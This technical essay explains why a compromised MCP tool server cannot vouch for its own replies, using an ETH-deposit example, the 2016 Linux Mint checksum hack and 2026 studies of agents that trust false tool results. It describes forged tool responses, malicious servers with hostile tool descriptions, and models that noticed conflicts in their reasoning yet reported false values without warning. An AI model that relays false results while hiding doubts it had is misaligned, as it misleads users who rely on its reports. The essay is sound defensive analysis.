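# Why a compromised tool server cannot authenticate its own responses, and what can verify them instead

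## How an agent gets outside data, and what a signature proves

An AI agent is a language model joined to ordinary software that carries out the steps the model proposes. The model takes in and produces text but cannot open a network connection, so after training, data about a bank balance or a blockchain reaches it only when the software around it, the *host*, fetches that data and adds it to the model's input. The host gets the data from a *tool server*, a program that answers requests for data or performs actions. Many tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common message format that Anthropic popularized in November 2024. By May 2026, MCP had become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context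 Protocol*, collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries.

An agent that gets outside data through a tool server sees only what the server sends. An attacker who takes over the server controls the program that attaches signatures, checksums and "verified" labels, and can attach them to false data just as the server would have attached them to true data. Some other checks still work after such an attack. They differ in their inputs and in whose keys they depend on. Telling them apart requires knowing which machines handle a piece of data on its way to the model, and what a signature on it proves when it arrives.

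### One call, hop by hop

Take a seller whose agent has the instruction to release goods once the buyer's deposit of 40 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) is final. The buyer claims to have paid and sends a transaction hash, the 32-byte identifier of a payment. No such payment exists. The agent's question travels like this:

1. The host sends the model its fixed instructions, the descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with the name of a tool and its parameters, here perhaps `check_deposit` and the buyer's transaction hash.
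2. A component of the host, the client, turns this reply into a request. Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), each client talks to exactly one server. The request is a short piece of structured text in a format named JSON-RPC: the method `tools/call`, the tool's name, the arguments.
3. The tool server receives the request. It may run on the same machine as the host or on a stranger's machine across the internet. In the protocol version of July 2026, as Model Context Protocol (2026) announced, any request can land on any copy of a server behind a load balancer, so one more machine may handle the message on the way.
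4. The tool server needs an Ethereum node, a computer that follows the chain and answers questions about it. It can run one or buy access from an RPC provider, a company that runs nodes and answers remote procedure calls. GetBlock's *Ethereum(ETH)* is a typical offer, aimed at customers who do not want to run their own infrastructure.
5. The provider's node looks up the transaction in its copy of the chain and replies to the tool server.
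6. The tool server writes a result, and the host adds it to the conversation for the model to read. In the simplest case the result is one item of plain text and a flag for errors. The weather example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) consists of three lines: the city, the temperature and the conditions.

Checking the deposit takes two lookups. According to *JSON-RPC API*, ethereum.org's reference for these calls, `eth_getTransactionReceipt` returns a record with a status of 1 for success or 0 for failure, but not the amount. `eth_getTransactionByHash` returns the amount in wei (10^18 wei make one ETH). For a real deposit of 40 ETH, the server would get status `0x1`, the seller's address as recipient and a value of `0x22b1c8c1227a00000`, which is 40 × 10^18 in hexadecimal. A well-designed server also compares the block number with that of the latest *finalized* block, since the newest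 blocks can still drop out of the chain. An honest node returns `null` for both lookups of the buyer's invented hash.

An attacker at one of the hops can replace `null` with two well-formed records, or skip the records and write the final text, so that the model reads something like "Deposit confirmed: 40 ETH, finalized". Under the Model Context Protocol specification, clients should validate results before passing them to the model and should check structured results against a schema (the expected fields and their types). The forged result still passes, because the schema check can require that the amount be a number but has no access to the chain.

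Under the protocol's design, the host also keeps the full conversation and sends a server only the context it needs. This helps privacy but does little against this attack, because the request contains the transaction hash, and a dishonest buyer working with the attacker already knows what the agent will do with the answer.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A *hash function* takes data of any length and returns a short string of fixed length. Ethereum's hash function, Keccak-256, turns the text "hello world" into 32 bytes that begin `0x47173285` and end `4cb01fad`. Changing one letter gives a completely different output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Computing a hash requires no key, so an attacker can hash forged data as easily as anyone else. A verifier can therefore use a hash to detect forged data only if they got the correct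 hash separately from the data.

A *message authentication code* takes a message and a secret key and returns a short tag. The verifier, who holds the same key, recomputes the tag and compares the two. A match means someone with the key made the tag. Since the verifier also has the key, a third party cannot tell from the tag whether the sender or the verifier made it.

A *digital signature* uses two keys, one private and one public. Signing takes a message and the private key and returns a signature. Verifying takes the message, the signature and the matching public key and returns yes or no. Anyone can hold the public key without being able to sign. The verifier must already have the right public key. If the host accepts whatever key arrives with the answer, an attacker can send a new public key and sign with the matching private key.

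Signing a message does not involve checking whether it is true. Ethereum's `eth_sign` call, for example, takes an address and a message. The node adds a fixed prefix and the message's length, hashes the result, and signs the hash with the private key of that address, provided the owner has unlocked it. The sample message in *JSON-RPC API* is the four bytes `0xdeadbeaf`, which assert nothing, yet a signature over them is as valid as any other. The node would sign the sentence "the deposit has arrived" in the same way whether or not a deposit had arrived.

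### Origin, integrity, freshness, truth

People call a signed message "authentic" or "verified", and the words blur four properties that can come apart.

*Origin* means that someone able to use a particular private key produced the signature. Attributing the signature to the company named on the key assumes that the company has kept everyone else from using that key.

*Integrity since signing* means that the host received the same bytes that were signed. Checking the signature detects edits made after signing, but not edits made before it.

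*Freshness* means that the signature belongs to the current exchange, not an older one. Suppose the seller's address held 40 ETH last month, the server signed a correct statement of that balance, and the seller has since moved the money. Anyone who kept a copy can resend the statement today, and it will still pass checks of origin and integrity. The NSA recommends that MCP messages carry expiry times and data that guard against such replays. A common safeguard is a nonce, a random number that the host puts in its request and the server must sign together with its answer. A nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the data may be older, as when a server signs a balance from yesterday's cache with a nonce it received a second ago.

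*Truth* means that the statement matches the world (here, that the 40 ETH is on the chain). Verification uses only a message, a signature and a public key, so the result is the same whether or not the deposit exists. According to the *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024) from W3C, the web standards consortium, the verifiability of a signed credential such as a diploma "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein", and a verifier who has established that a credential is authentic and current still has to decide whether to rely on its claims.

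Signatures are still useful. If the signer is honest and well informed, knowing that a message came from them is a good reason to believe it, and most everyday uses of signatures depend on this. A compromised server no longer meets that condition, but its signatures look exactly the same as before.

### How far TLS reaches

TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, protects most web traffic. The client checks the server's certificate, and the two then encrypt and authenticate everything they exchange. MCP relies on TLS for this protection. The NSA points out that MCP itself does not check message integrity and cannot enforce or verify encryption.

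According to the IETF's internet standard *HTTP Message Signatures*, TLS guarantees integrity and authenticity only over a single TLS connection, and the path between a client and an application may consist of several, for instance when a gateway in front of the application ends the encryption. The deposit query can easily cross four links: host to load balancer, load balancer to tool server, tool server to the provider's gateway, and gateway to node. Between links, a machine decrypts the message, handles it unencrypted and encrypts it again for the next link, though it may skip the re-encryption inside a company's own network.

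The host checks only the tool server's certificate and never sees the RPC provider's. If an attacker changes the answer in the tool server's memory, the host still receives the false answer over a valid TLS connection with a genuine certificate. When the tool server runs on the user's own machine, the host usually connects to it through a plain pipe between two processes, and TLS covers only the server's connection to the RPC provider.

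A signature over the message itself protects it for more of its route, because the signature travels with the message through every gateway. If a load balancer changes one digit of a signed answer, the signature will fail verification. How much protection this gives depends on who signs and what the attacker controls.

### Four attackers

Suppose the host already holds the tool server's correct public key, the server signs every answer together with the host's nonce, and the host checks the signature and the nonce. This is more than MCP requires; the NSA describes signatures inside the message as an extension developers could add. The table shows what such a signature still proves, depending on what the attacker controls.

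| The attacker controls | Origin | Integrity since signing | Freshness | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A network link | Yes | Yes | Yes, thanks to the nonce | As far as the server itself is right |
| Stored files, but no key | Yes | Yes | Of the signature, not of the files | No, if the server reads an altered file before it signs |
| The live server and the use of its keys | Only that the key made the signature | Yes, for text the attacker chose | Of the signature only | No |
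| The source | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Against an attacker on the network link, the signature does everything one could ask of it. This attacker can read, change, delay or drop messages but has no signing key. A compromised load balancer belongs here too, as long as the tool server behind it does the signing: TLS has already ended at the load balancer, and the signature still exposes a change. (No signature can force an answer to arrive, so the attacker can always keep the agent waiting.)

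Signatures offer only partial protection when an attacker alters stored files. Li and Gao found that configuration examples on one registry, mcp.so, could expose server owners' access tokens, and that an attacker could use such a token to alter an otherwise benign server. If the owner signed the files before the tampering, anyone who checks that signature will detect the change. But the server signs its answers after the tampering, so if the attacker has edited a cached table of deposits, an uncompromised server will read the false row, sign it with a fresh nonce and send it out. If the altered file is the server's own program, the attacker will control the live server once it restarts.

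An attacker in the live server can read requests, choose replies and have them signed without stealing the key. Even if the key is locked inside a special chip, the chip still signs what the server sends it, just as `eth_sign` signs any bytes for a caller once the address is unlocked. Li and Gao's threat model covers adversaries who control or hijack servers, with secure links and an uncompromised model. Their scanning tool flagged 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities. These findings concern ways to break into servers and misleading tool descriptions, so they don't measure how often servers return false data.

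Approval at installation gives no lasting protection either. The NSA recounts a demonstration in which a malicious MCP server advertised a harmless instruction when the user installed it and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The next section argues that no form of self-signed evidence can catch an attacker in the live server.

The same attacker can instead sit one hop further back, at the RPC provider. The uncompromised tool server then queries the deposit, receives two forged records, and signs what it received. The response's origin, integrity and freshness all hold, but the deposit does not exist. Securing the tool server does not protect the host against this attack unless the server also checks the provider independently.

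The source is where the data originates, before any server relays it. For the deposit, the source is the Ethereum chain, and an attacker there would have to make the network accept a payment that should not count. For an exchange rate or a delivery status, the source may be a single company's database, which an attacker could change with one stolen password. Every relay would then pass on the false entry unchanged, and the source's own signature on it would still be valid.

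## Why a response cannot vouch for itself

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* paraphrases the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid's remark that it is ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way. Reid was writing about attempts to show by reasoning that reason is reliable. The same problem arises when a host relies on a tool server's own statement that its data are genuine. With a server, though, we can specify exactly when the answer is useless by listing what an attacker would need to answer just as an honest server would.

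### Two worlds, one transcript

The earlier example of the seller's agent and the 40 ETH has two possible versions. In world A, the tool server is honest and the buyer has paid. In world B, an attacker controls the server and the buyer has paid nothing. In both, the host has a *transcript* of everything that passes between it and the server, including the request, the reply, any signature or label, and any further questions and answers. The host has to accept or reject the deposit using the transcript and whatever information it had beforehand.

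The argument has three premises:

1. In world B the attacker can use every key that the honest server uses in world A.
2. The attacker can obtain, or convincingly invent, everything else that goes into an honest reply: the request and its nonce, the time, the server's program, the records from the Ethereum node.
3. Nothing else the host knows differs between the two worlds. It holds the same public keys in both and has no second view of the blockchain.

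In world A the server runs its program on its keys, the request and the real payment records, and sends the result. In world B the attacker runs the same program with the same keys and the same request, but feeds it invented records: a status of 1, the seller's address, a value of 40 ETH, a block number old enough to count as final. The output is the reply an honest server would have sent if the buyer had paid. Some signature schemes use random numbers, and the attacker draws those in the same way. So the two transcripts need not match character for character on a given day, but every possible transcript is as probable in world B as in world A. The host's decision depends on the transcript, its prior knowledge and perhaps some random choices of its own. None of these has a different distribution in the two worlds, and therefore

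P(accept | A) = P(accept | B).

A host that accepts 99% of real deposits in world A will also accept 99% of nonexistent ones in world B. It can lower the second rate only by lowering the first by the same amount, so to reject every nonexistent deposit, it must also reject every real one.

The derivation does not depend on how the host decides, whether with a five-line script that checks a signature or a language model that thinks for an hour. (The next section covers how models react to such labels.) It also does not require a flaw in the cryptography, since the signature is valid in both worlds and nobody has forged anything in the cryptographic sense.

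Real attackers may satisfy the second premise only approximately. If the probability of every set of transcripts differs by at most δ between the two worlds, the acceptance rates also differ by at most δ. If δ is one percentage point, a host that accepts 99% of real deposits must still accept at least 98% of invented ones. A careless attacker might get the seller's address wrong or name a block that does not exist yet. A host should check for such mistakes, but finding none does not show that the server is honest, because a careful attacker would avoid them too.

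### The same argument in probabilities

Suppose the host starts with a 1% probability that the data in a reply are false. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds that the data are false by the ratio of how often that evidence accompanies false data to how often it accompanies true data. If a server adds "verified" to true and false data equally often, the ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 1% even after ten such labels.

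A check the attacker does not control might pass 99% of true values and 2% of false ones. If 1% of all values are false, then 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of all values are true and pass, while 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02% are false and pass. About 0.02% of the values that pass are therefore false, or one in 4,900.

| Evidence in the reply's favour | Accompanies true data | Accompanies false data | Probability of false data afterwards |
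| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label on every reply | 100% | 100% | 1% |
| Label that honest servers sometimes omit | 95% | 100% | 1.05% |
| Outside check | 99% | 2% | 0.02% |
| The same check under the attacker's control | 99% | 99% | 1% |

In the row where the label is occasionally missing, the label's presence makes the data slightly more suspect, because the attacker never omits it. The bottom row matters more in practice. The 2% has to hold for false values chosen by an attacker. If it was measured on random errors, the check may catch typing mistakes but pass nearly every deliberately false value. A host that mistakes a label for the outside check will estimate the risk as one in 4,900 when it is one in 100.

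(A failed check is weaker evidence than one might expect. True values fail it 1% of the time, and true values are far more common, so about half of all failures are false alarms. The host should hold the goods and look further.)

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) imagines a visitor to an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. The visitor asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says yes. Barnett calls this "self-verification" and holds that it justifies nothing. If all three types are equally common, the probabilities after a yes are 40% knight, 40% knave and 20% fool, because knights and knaves always say yes and fools do so half the time. The answer makes a fool less likely, but a knight is still no more likely than a knave. Similarly, a server's own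 labels and checksums can help against random mistakes but not against an attacker who is trying to pass the checks.

Barnett also argues, with qualifications, that a questionable source's testimony about itself is no less trustworthy than its testimony about anything else, because one should not trust such a source on any subject. In the deposit example, ignoring the word "verified" does not make the host any safer if it still acts on the "40 ETH" beside it, because both come from the same server. If the host is right to be 99% confident in the amount, that confidence comes from what it already knew about servers of this kind.

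### Checksums, scores and second calls

Operators and developers add many things to a reply to make it more trustworthy. The additions below all fail for the same reason against an attacker in the live server, though each is useful against some lesser fault.

A checksum is a hash published so that people can compare it with the file they received. It doesn't protect against a compromised server if that server supplies both the file and the checksum. In a 2016 mailing-list discussion at openSUSE, a Linux distribution, one contributor observed that the project stored its checksums next to its downloads, which made them useless against an attack, though they still showed whether a download had completed. He suggested putting copies on the project's wiki, which ran separately from the download servers. An attacker would then have had to alter both systems.

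A signature made with the server's own key cannot authenticate a response from a compromised server, because the attacker can use that key. A nonce prevents replays of old responses, but the host sends the nonce in its request, so the attacker can have it signed along with a false response.

A confidence score is a number, such as 0.98, that a server attaches to its answer. A score from an honest server can be informative. For example, a weather service might be right nine times in ten when it reports 0.9, and the host could learn this by tracking its forecasts. But an attacker who controls the server can set the score to any value, so if the host accepts every answer scored above 0.95, the attacker can get a false answer accepted by reporting 0.96.

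Some servers offer a separate tool for checking results, but this isn't an independent check because both calls go to the same machine. *MCPShield* (2026), which tests a defence for agents on malicious servers from several benchmark suites, describes a server that offers ordinary tools named `check` and `compute` beside hostile near-copies such as `m_check`. The hostile tool's description says that it takes priority for certain jobs, such as checking a log file, and an agent that follows the description classifies malicious files as safe. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for securing tool definitions, describes a fake document scanner that sends every document to the attacker and may then return "No PII found", meaning that the document contains no personal information. Both examples are constructed attacks, so they show how such a tool could mislead an agent but not how often this happens.

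Asking the same question twice catches random errors, because they probably won't repeat, but a compromised server will repeat a deliberate error. Another server in *MCPShield* offers a weather tool whose description introduces a "system maintenance" policy that systematically shifts the temperature readings. If the shift is always three degrees, a second call will be wrong by the same amount and the two readings will agree. For the deposit, the attacker only has to store the false answer under the buyer's transaction hash and return it on request.

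Using a server for a long time can provide no better evidence of its reliability than repeating a call. Barnett retells the story of Roxanne, a driver whose only information about her fuel tank is the gauge. On ten days she reads the gauge, believes it, and notes that it was right, so she credits it with a perfect record. An agent's log of 10,000 "successful" lookups is the same kind of record if the only evidence of success is that the server returned no error.

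### The Linux Mint website, February 2016

A 2016 attack on Linux Mint, an operating system, illustrates the weakness of publishing a checksum beside the file. The Linux Mint website offered ISO images, the large files used to install the system, and listed a checksum for each one, computed with an older hash function called MD5. On February 20, intruders got into the site through its WordPress installation and pointed the download links for the 17.3 Cinnamon edition at a copy with a backdoor.

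gHacks' *Linux Mint hacked, ISO images compromised* (2016) reported in an update that the attacker had changed the checksum on the site so that the hacked images would verify. In the comments below Linux Mint's notice of the attack, a reader asked what had been affected, and the project's leader, Clement Lefebvre, named the MD5 sums and the download links. When another reader asked why only the links had changed and not the displayed sums, he replied that the attackers could change anything in the database, "so both md5s and links to mirrors". The false sums may therefore not have been displayed the whole time, but the attackers controlled them and did not need to find a weakness in MD5.

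A visitor who downloaded the altered image and compared it with the altered sum would have seen a match, just as with the genuine files. Information outside the website exposed the attack. According to Lefebvre, the project heard of it so quickly because people found contradictory MD5 sums, which they could do because copies of the sums existed in many places. The third premise of the two-world argument failed for those people, because they knew something that differed between a genuine website and a hacked one.

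Several readers asked why the Linux Mint site did not use HTTPS. Lefebvre promised that it would, but said HTTPS would have delivered the same hacked information. Another reader pointed out that the notice listing the correct checksums was also on the project's own site, and asked how anyone could confirm them. Lefebvre pointed to a separate download mirror that carried signed SHA-256 sums. Motherboard advised its readers to compare their files with the hashes on the Linux Mint site, but noted that this assumed the hackers had not tampered with the hashes too.

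The signed checksums were a working remedy, but few people knew about them. *Backdoored Linux Mint, and the Perils of Checksums*, a blog post about the attack, notes that the project signed its releases with a PGP key but did not mention this on the download page. *Hacked Linux Mint*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of such attacks, records that the attackers compromised the publishing infrastructure but not the developers' keys. They could therefore have altered the signed list of checksums, but could not have produced a valid signature for the altered version. A user would still have needed the right public key, and one reader warned that an attacker could replace a link to the key as easily as a link to an image. He suggested that community members sign the project's key with their own.

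The attack lasted about a day. The attacker claimed to control "a few hundred" installations out of more than a thousand downloads, according to *Hacker Explains How He Put “Backdoor” in Hundreds of Linux Mint Downloads*. Linux Mint's *Monthly News* (2016) reported that the project afterwards moved most of its sites to HTTPS to protect against interception and decided to display SHA-256 sums and signature information more prominently.

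### What a server's own signature is good for

Signing replies is still useful because the signature protects them between the server and the host and provides evidence for later use. Suppose the seller releases the goods and then discovers that no payment exists. The seller can use the signed reply to show an insurer or a court that the server's key signed the words "40 ETH, finalized", and the operator cannot claim that the seller made them up. The operator may answer that an intruder used the key, but then the dispute is about who should bear the loss for a poorly guarded key, and the seller is in a much better position than with an unsigned reply. This gives the operator a reason to be honest and careful, but it gives an intruder none, because the signature carries the operator's name.

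Signatures can also prove that a server has contradicted itself. Suppose the attacker tells the seller that a certain block contains the buyer's transaction, and tells another client that it does not. Anyone who holds both signed statements can show that at least one is false without checking the blockchain. The statements have to be specific. An account's balance can be 40 ETH at one time and zero at another, so two different balances are contradictory only if they refer to the same block. Clients also have to compare the statements they receive, because an attacker may lie to one seller and tell everyone else the truth.

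### Locked keys, good records and spot checks

Keeping a server's key in a hardware security module, a chip that never reveals it, is a common reply to the argument but does not refute it, because the first premise requires only that the attacker can use the key. The module does stop an attacker from copying the key and signing from elsewhere after the operator has cleaned up the server.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) tested a related case, in which a malicious tool server gives misleading tool descriptions to agents that request signatures from hardware-held keys. An automated judge reviewed 264 signing requests and approved them all. All 132 blocks came from a fixed rule that referred the request to a human. The attack in these tests came through the agent rather than through a hijacked server, but in both cases the key has not been stolen and a caller asks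 the hardware to sign the wrong thing.

A long record of correct answers, if someone checked them independently, is evidence that the server was reliable during that period. It does not guarantee that the next reply is correct, because somebody may have broken in since. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an attacker who takes over a server weeks after a security team has audited and approved it, then rewrites a tool's description so that it leaks the users' login keys. After being attacked itself, Linux Mint warned that a software archive could offer legitimate packages for months and then suddenly distribute malware to thousands of users who had come to accept its updates. An attacker who plans this from the start will build up the same clean record as an honest operator, so the record cannot show which of them runs the server.

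*MCP-38* lists remedies that include tool manifests signed by the server's operator and client-side storage of the hashes of approved tool definitions. If the attacker has the operator's key, a signed manifest is just another case of the server vouching for itself. The stored hash can still reveal a changed definition, because the client recorded it before the attack, but it doesn't cover the answers the tool returns. Signed software has the same gap. In the release scheme that *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) examines, the publisher's signature covers a hidden routine along with the rest of the code.

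The host can occasionally test the server with a question whose answer it already knows from elsewhere. These tests catch a server that lies often, but they are unlikely to catch one that lies rarely. If one answer in 10,000 is false, 100 random checks will find a false one with a probability of 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1%. To reach 95%, the host would need about 30,000 checks. If 100 checks all pass, the host can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that the server lies less than about 3% of the time, which is weak assurance for a seller who can lose 40 ETH to a single lie.

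Even these figures hold only if the attacker cannot tell the tests from the real questions. A test about a well-known old transaction is easy to recognize, and an attacker who answers every test truthfully and lies only about the buyer's deposit will pass all 30,000. Random sampling suits a server whose errors are spread evenly and each cause little loss. For large payments, the host does better to check the server's reply about each one against another source before releasing anything.

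### Where the premises fail

Some replies from a compromised server are nevertheless good evidence, because one of the premises does not hold for them.

The attacker may lack a key that an honest reply needs. If a bank signed an account statement on its own machines and the tool server only passes it along, controlling the server does not help the attacker change the balance. The same applies to data that somebody signed before the compromise, as long as the attacker cannot use the signing key now. If the signature was made with the server's own key, the attacker can sign a false record today and date it last month, and the host cannot tell it from a real one unless the host kept a copy from that time. Even without access to the key, the attacker can withhold the signed data or send an outdated version.

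The host can sometimes check a response against a value recorded in advance. In the *Hardware Keystores* tests, an operator could record the hash of the exact payload the agent was supposed to sign. When an attack substituted a different payload, the hash did not match and the system rejected it. This works only if the operator knows the payload beforehand. An instruction such as "process my inbox and sign what needs signing" gives the operator no hash to record, and the system handled those cases with the rule that calls in a human. Similarly, a seller who asks whether a deposit has arrived cannot record the correct answer in advance, because the seller does not yet know it.

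Outside checks also require trust, because the bank's key or the second source could be compromised too, and neither can vouch for itself any better than the tool server can. Every verifier therefore has to start from something it accepts without proof from the exchange itself. Reid made a similar assumption about human faculties. Alston (1985), in *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles*, quotes his "first principle" that the natural faculties by which people distinguish truth from error "are not fallacious". Nobody can test all their faculties without relying on them, but a host can check one server against something outside it, so an attacker has to control both the server and whatever the host consults. How much harder that is depends on whether the two can fail together.

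Finally, the host can recompute some results. If a server claims that 8,051 is 83 × 97, the host can multiply the two numbers. This check works no matter who controls the server, because a wrong pair of factors would give a different product, so the second premise fails here. For the deposit, it fails only in part. An Ethereum transaction hash is the hash of the signed transaction, so if the server returns the whole transaction, the host can hash it and compare the result with the identifier it got from the buyer. If the server had changed the amount from 4 ETH to 40, the hashes would differ. But the buyer could also sign a transfer of 40 ETH, send its hash to the seller and never submit the transfer to the network. The hashes would then match even though the seller had not been paid. To show that the payment is on the chain, the host needs evidence from the chain itself or from a source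 the attacker does not control.

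## Whether a language model can tell that a tool result is false

A language model can check a tool result against what it learned in training, which an attacker in the tool server does not control. When asked which animal first orbited the Earth, an honest search tool returns Laika. If a compromised tool returns Albert II, a monkey that reached space but not orbit, a model that knows the answer has grounds to reject the reply. The attacker cannot make this lie look like an honest server's answer, so the second premise of the two-world argument fails.

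But agents mostly call tools for facts the model cannot have learned, such as today's exchange rate or a customer's balance. In the case of the seller's 40 ETH, the model's training does not help it decide, because that training is the same whether or not the buyer has paid.

In 2026, several research groups ran experiments to test whether a language model sticks to facts it has learned when a tool contradicts them.

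### Fourteen models, three corrupted tools

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested 14 models with three tools. They changed only the part of each tool's genuine output that mattered for the answer.

- **Web search.** The agents answered 418 factual questions with answers fixed as of April 21, 2026. Another model rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted the surrounding text. In the main condition the wrong answer was plausible, for instance a former German chancellor in place of the current one.
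- **Sub-agent.** This is a second language model to which the agent hands part of its work. The agents had to summarize three documents and received a five-sentence summary of each, without the text. The researchers replaced one main claim per summary, so that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, used convolution instead of attention.
- **Code executor.** The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems by running code. The researchers multiplied or divided every printed number by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

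The *adoption rate* is the share of cases in which an agent used the false content in its final answer, counting only cases in which the content reached the agent. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on items that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The table gives averages over the 14 models.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
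| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A model that doesn't know who the chancellor is has nothing better to go on than the search results, so a high adoption rate does not by itself show poor judgement. The override rate is harder to excuse, because the four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided but gave the tool's false number on 49% to 60% of the ones they had solved.

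The prompt may be part of the explanation, since it told the models to use the tool to solve the problem. When six of the models got the same false numbers in the user's message and had no tool, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, so they could evidently reject a wrong number. Adoption of search results did not fall and was 75.4% through the tool and 77.4% through the user's message.

Models resisted false results more when they were likely to know the subject. With false summaries, they adopted the error for 24.0% of papers published before their training ended and 55.4% of later ones. In the search test, they replaced a correct answer with the false one 59.7% of the time for facts that never change and 76.6% of the time for facts that change fast.

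The models were also less likely to accept crude errors, though an attacker who wants to be believed has no reason to make them. In the code test, they adopted the false number 56.3% of the time when it had the right sign and 14.7% when it did not. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the German chancellor, they adopted it 12.6% of the time on average.

A smaller test ran 90 of the search questions on four stronger models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. Their adoption rates ranged from 49% to 59% and their override rates from 33% to 40%. Each question was run only once, so the uncertainty is too large to rank the four models (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%). But the results show that the problem is not confined to small or cheap models.

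### Noticing an error and reporting it anyway

A false answer does less damage if the agent warns the user about it. In the search and code tests, 4.2% of the final answers that adopted false content included a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, produced most of these warnings, and without it the figure is 1.5%.

Models that gave no warning may still have noticed a problem. Nearly all of them made more calls to the code executor when its output was false. Yang and colleagues also examined two Qwen models that expose their full reasoning. The smaller one adopted a false number in 355 code runs, and its final answers contained no warning in any of them. Its reasoning included some mention of a conflict in 312 of these runs, counting remarks about rounding and formatting, and included the correct value in 259.

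The researchers also trained simple classifiers on three models' internal activations just after the first tool result, using only runs in which the model went on to accept that result. The classifiers separated true results from false ones almost perfectly. Pushing the activations in the direction associated with false results helped one model, Qwen3-30B, a little. At a mild setting, its adoption fell from 58% to 45% and its accuracy on false results rose from 23% to 29%, but at the strongest setting, its accuracy on *correct* results fell from 100% to 10%. Retraining did not do much better. Only one retraining method lowered adoption in all three models on which the researchers tried it, and it did so by at most 4.7 percentage points.

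The classifiers are promising for arithmetic, because the model can work out the answer itself. They would not help with the deposit, because a forged reply can match an honest one word for word and would then produce the same activations.

### Instructions to verify

Developers can also simply tell the model to be careful. Yang and colleagues tried three instructions on six models. "Compare" told the model to weigh the tool's result against what it already knew. "Verify" told it to make a substantively different follow-up call if the result conflicted with its knowledge. "Disclose" told it to report conflicting evidence to the user. These are the resulting adoption rates:

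| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

"Compare" lowered average accuracy from 94.2% to 90.9% when the search results were true, almost entirely because Qwen3-30B dropped from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model had started to reject good results as well. "Verify" left accuracy with true results roughly unchanged, and Yang and colleagues recommend it as a practical starting point.

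The instruction is a weak defence against a compromised server because it applies only if the result conflicts with something the model knows, and the model knows nothing that conflicts with a buyer having paid 40 ETH. In the search test, the follow-up call went to the same corrupted tool, which returned the false answer again. Asking the attacker again produces no new evidence, as the previous section argued.

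### Reliability labels

Yang and colleagues also attached labels to the false search results and told the models to consider the labels. The six models adopted the false answer in 75.4% of cases without a label, 74.9% with the label "High" reliability, and 70.3% with "Low". The difference between "High" and no label could be due to chance. "Low" reduced adoption by about four points when the researchers compared the same questions. Numerical scores and the names of sources had similarly small effects. When the models were not told to consider the labels, none of the labels had a statistically significant effect on average.

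The researchers suggest that search providers could attach such labels based on evidence about their results. An honest provider that knows one of its sources is poor could help its users a little this way. But an attacker who writes the label will never choose the only one that reduced adoption. The attacker can write "High" or omit the label, and adoption did not measurably differ between the two in this test. Making models pay more attention to labels would not help either, because the attacker sets them, as with the confidence scores in the previous section.

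(The test used labels only on false results, so it does not show how many true ones a model would reject because of a "Low" label.)

### What a second attempt can fix

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, studied agents that analyse tables of data. In their benchmark, ToxicBench, the tool runs correctly on the table, and then a program between the tool and the agent alters the result. For example, the tool might find that Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the agent reads that Store A did. The table is unchanged, so the agent can find the right answer by rechecking its rows.

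Agents built on a GPT model in three common software frameworks solved 92% to 99% of 118 tasks when the tool results were unaltered. With altered results, their success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. On 34 numerical tasks with altered results, GPT-5.4-mini solved 32% to 62%, depending on the framework, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 68% to 85%.

In these tests the program altered only the first suitable result, and later calls returned unaltered ones. Tao and Yin compared four procedures in this setting with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single attempt solved 89% of the tasks. Running the whole task again without showing the agent its first answer, and keeping the second answer, solved 100%. Giving the second run the first answer with instructions to verify it solved 90%, and adding a checklist of units, filters and similar points raised this to 97%. Human raters who judged a separate set of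 20 tasks rated instructed verification equal to the plain second attempt, so some of the gap may come from the automatic scoring. Telling the agent to verify its answer had no clear advantage over rerunning the task. The second attempt roughly doubled the average time, from 17 to 36 seconds.

A controlled test showed that trying again worked because the tool returned clean evidence the second time. The test used 24 questions about three public data tables, with two second attempts at each. When the second response was clean, agents that started afresh were right 48 times out of 48, and agents that reviewed their earlier work were right 47 times. When the tool again returned corrupted evidence about the target value, both kinds of agent were right 0 times out of 48. Only the evidence differed between the two cases, since the models and instructions were the same.

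Tao and Yin then let the program alter each later result too, with a probability between 25% and 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a fresh, relevant check and still gave the false answer. In 78 of these, every such check returned corrupted evidence. In the other 23, at least one check returned an unaltered result, although that result may not have contained enough to settle the question.

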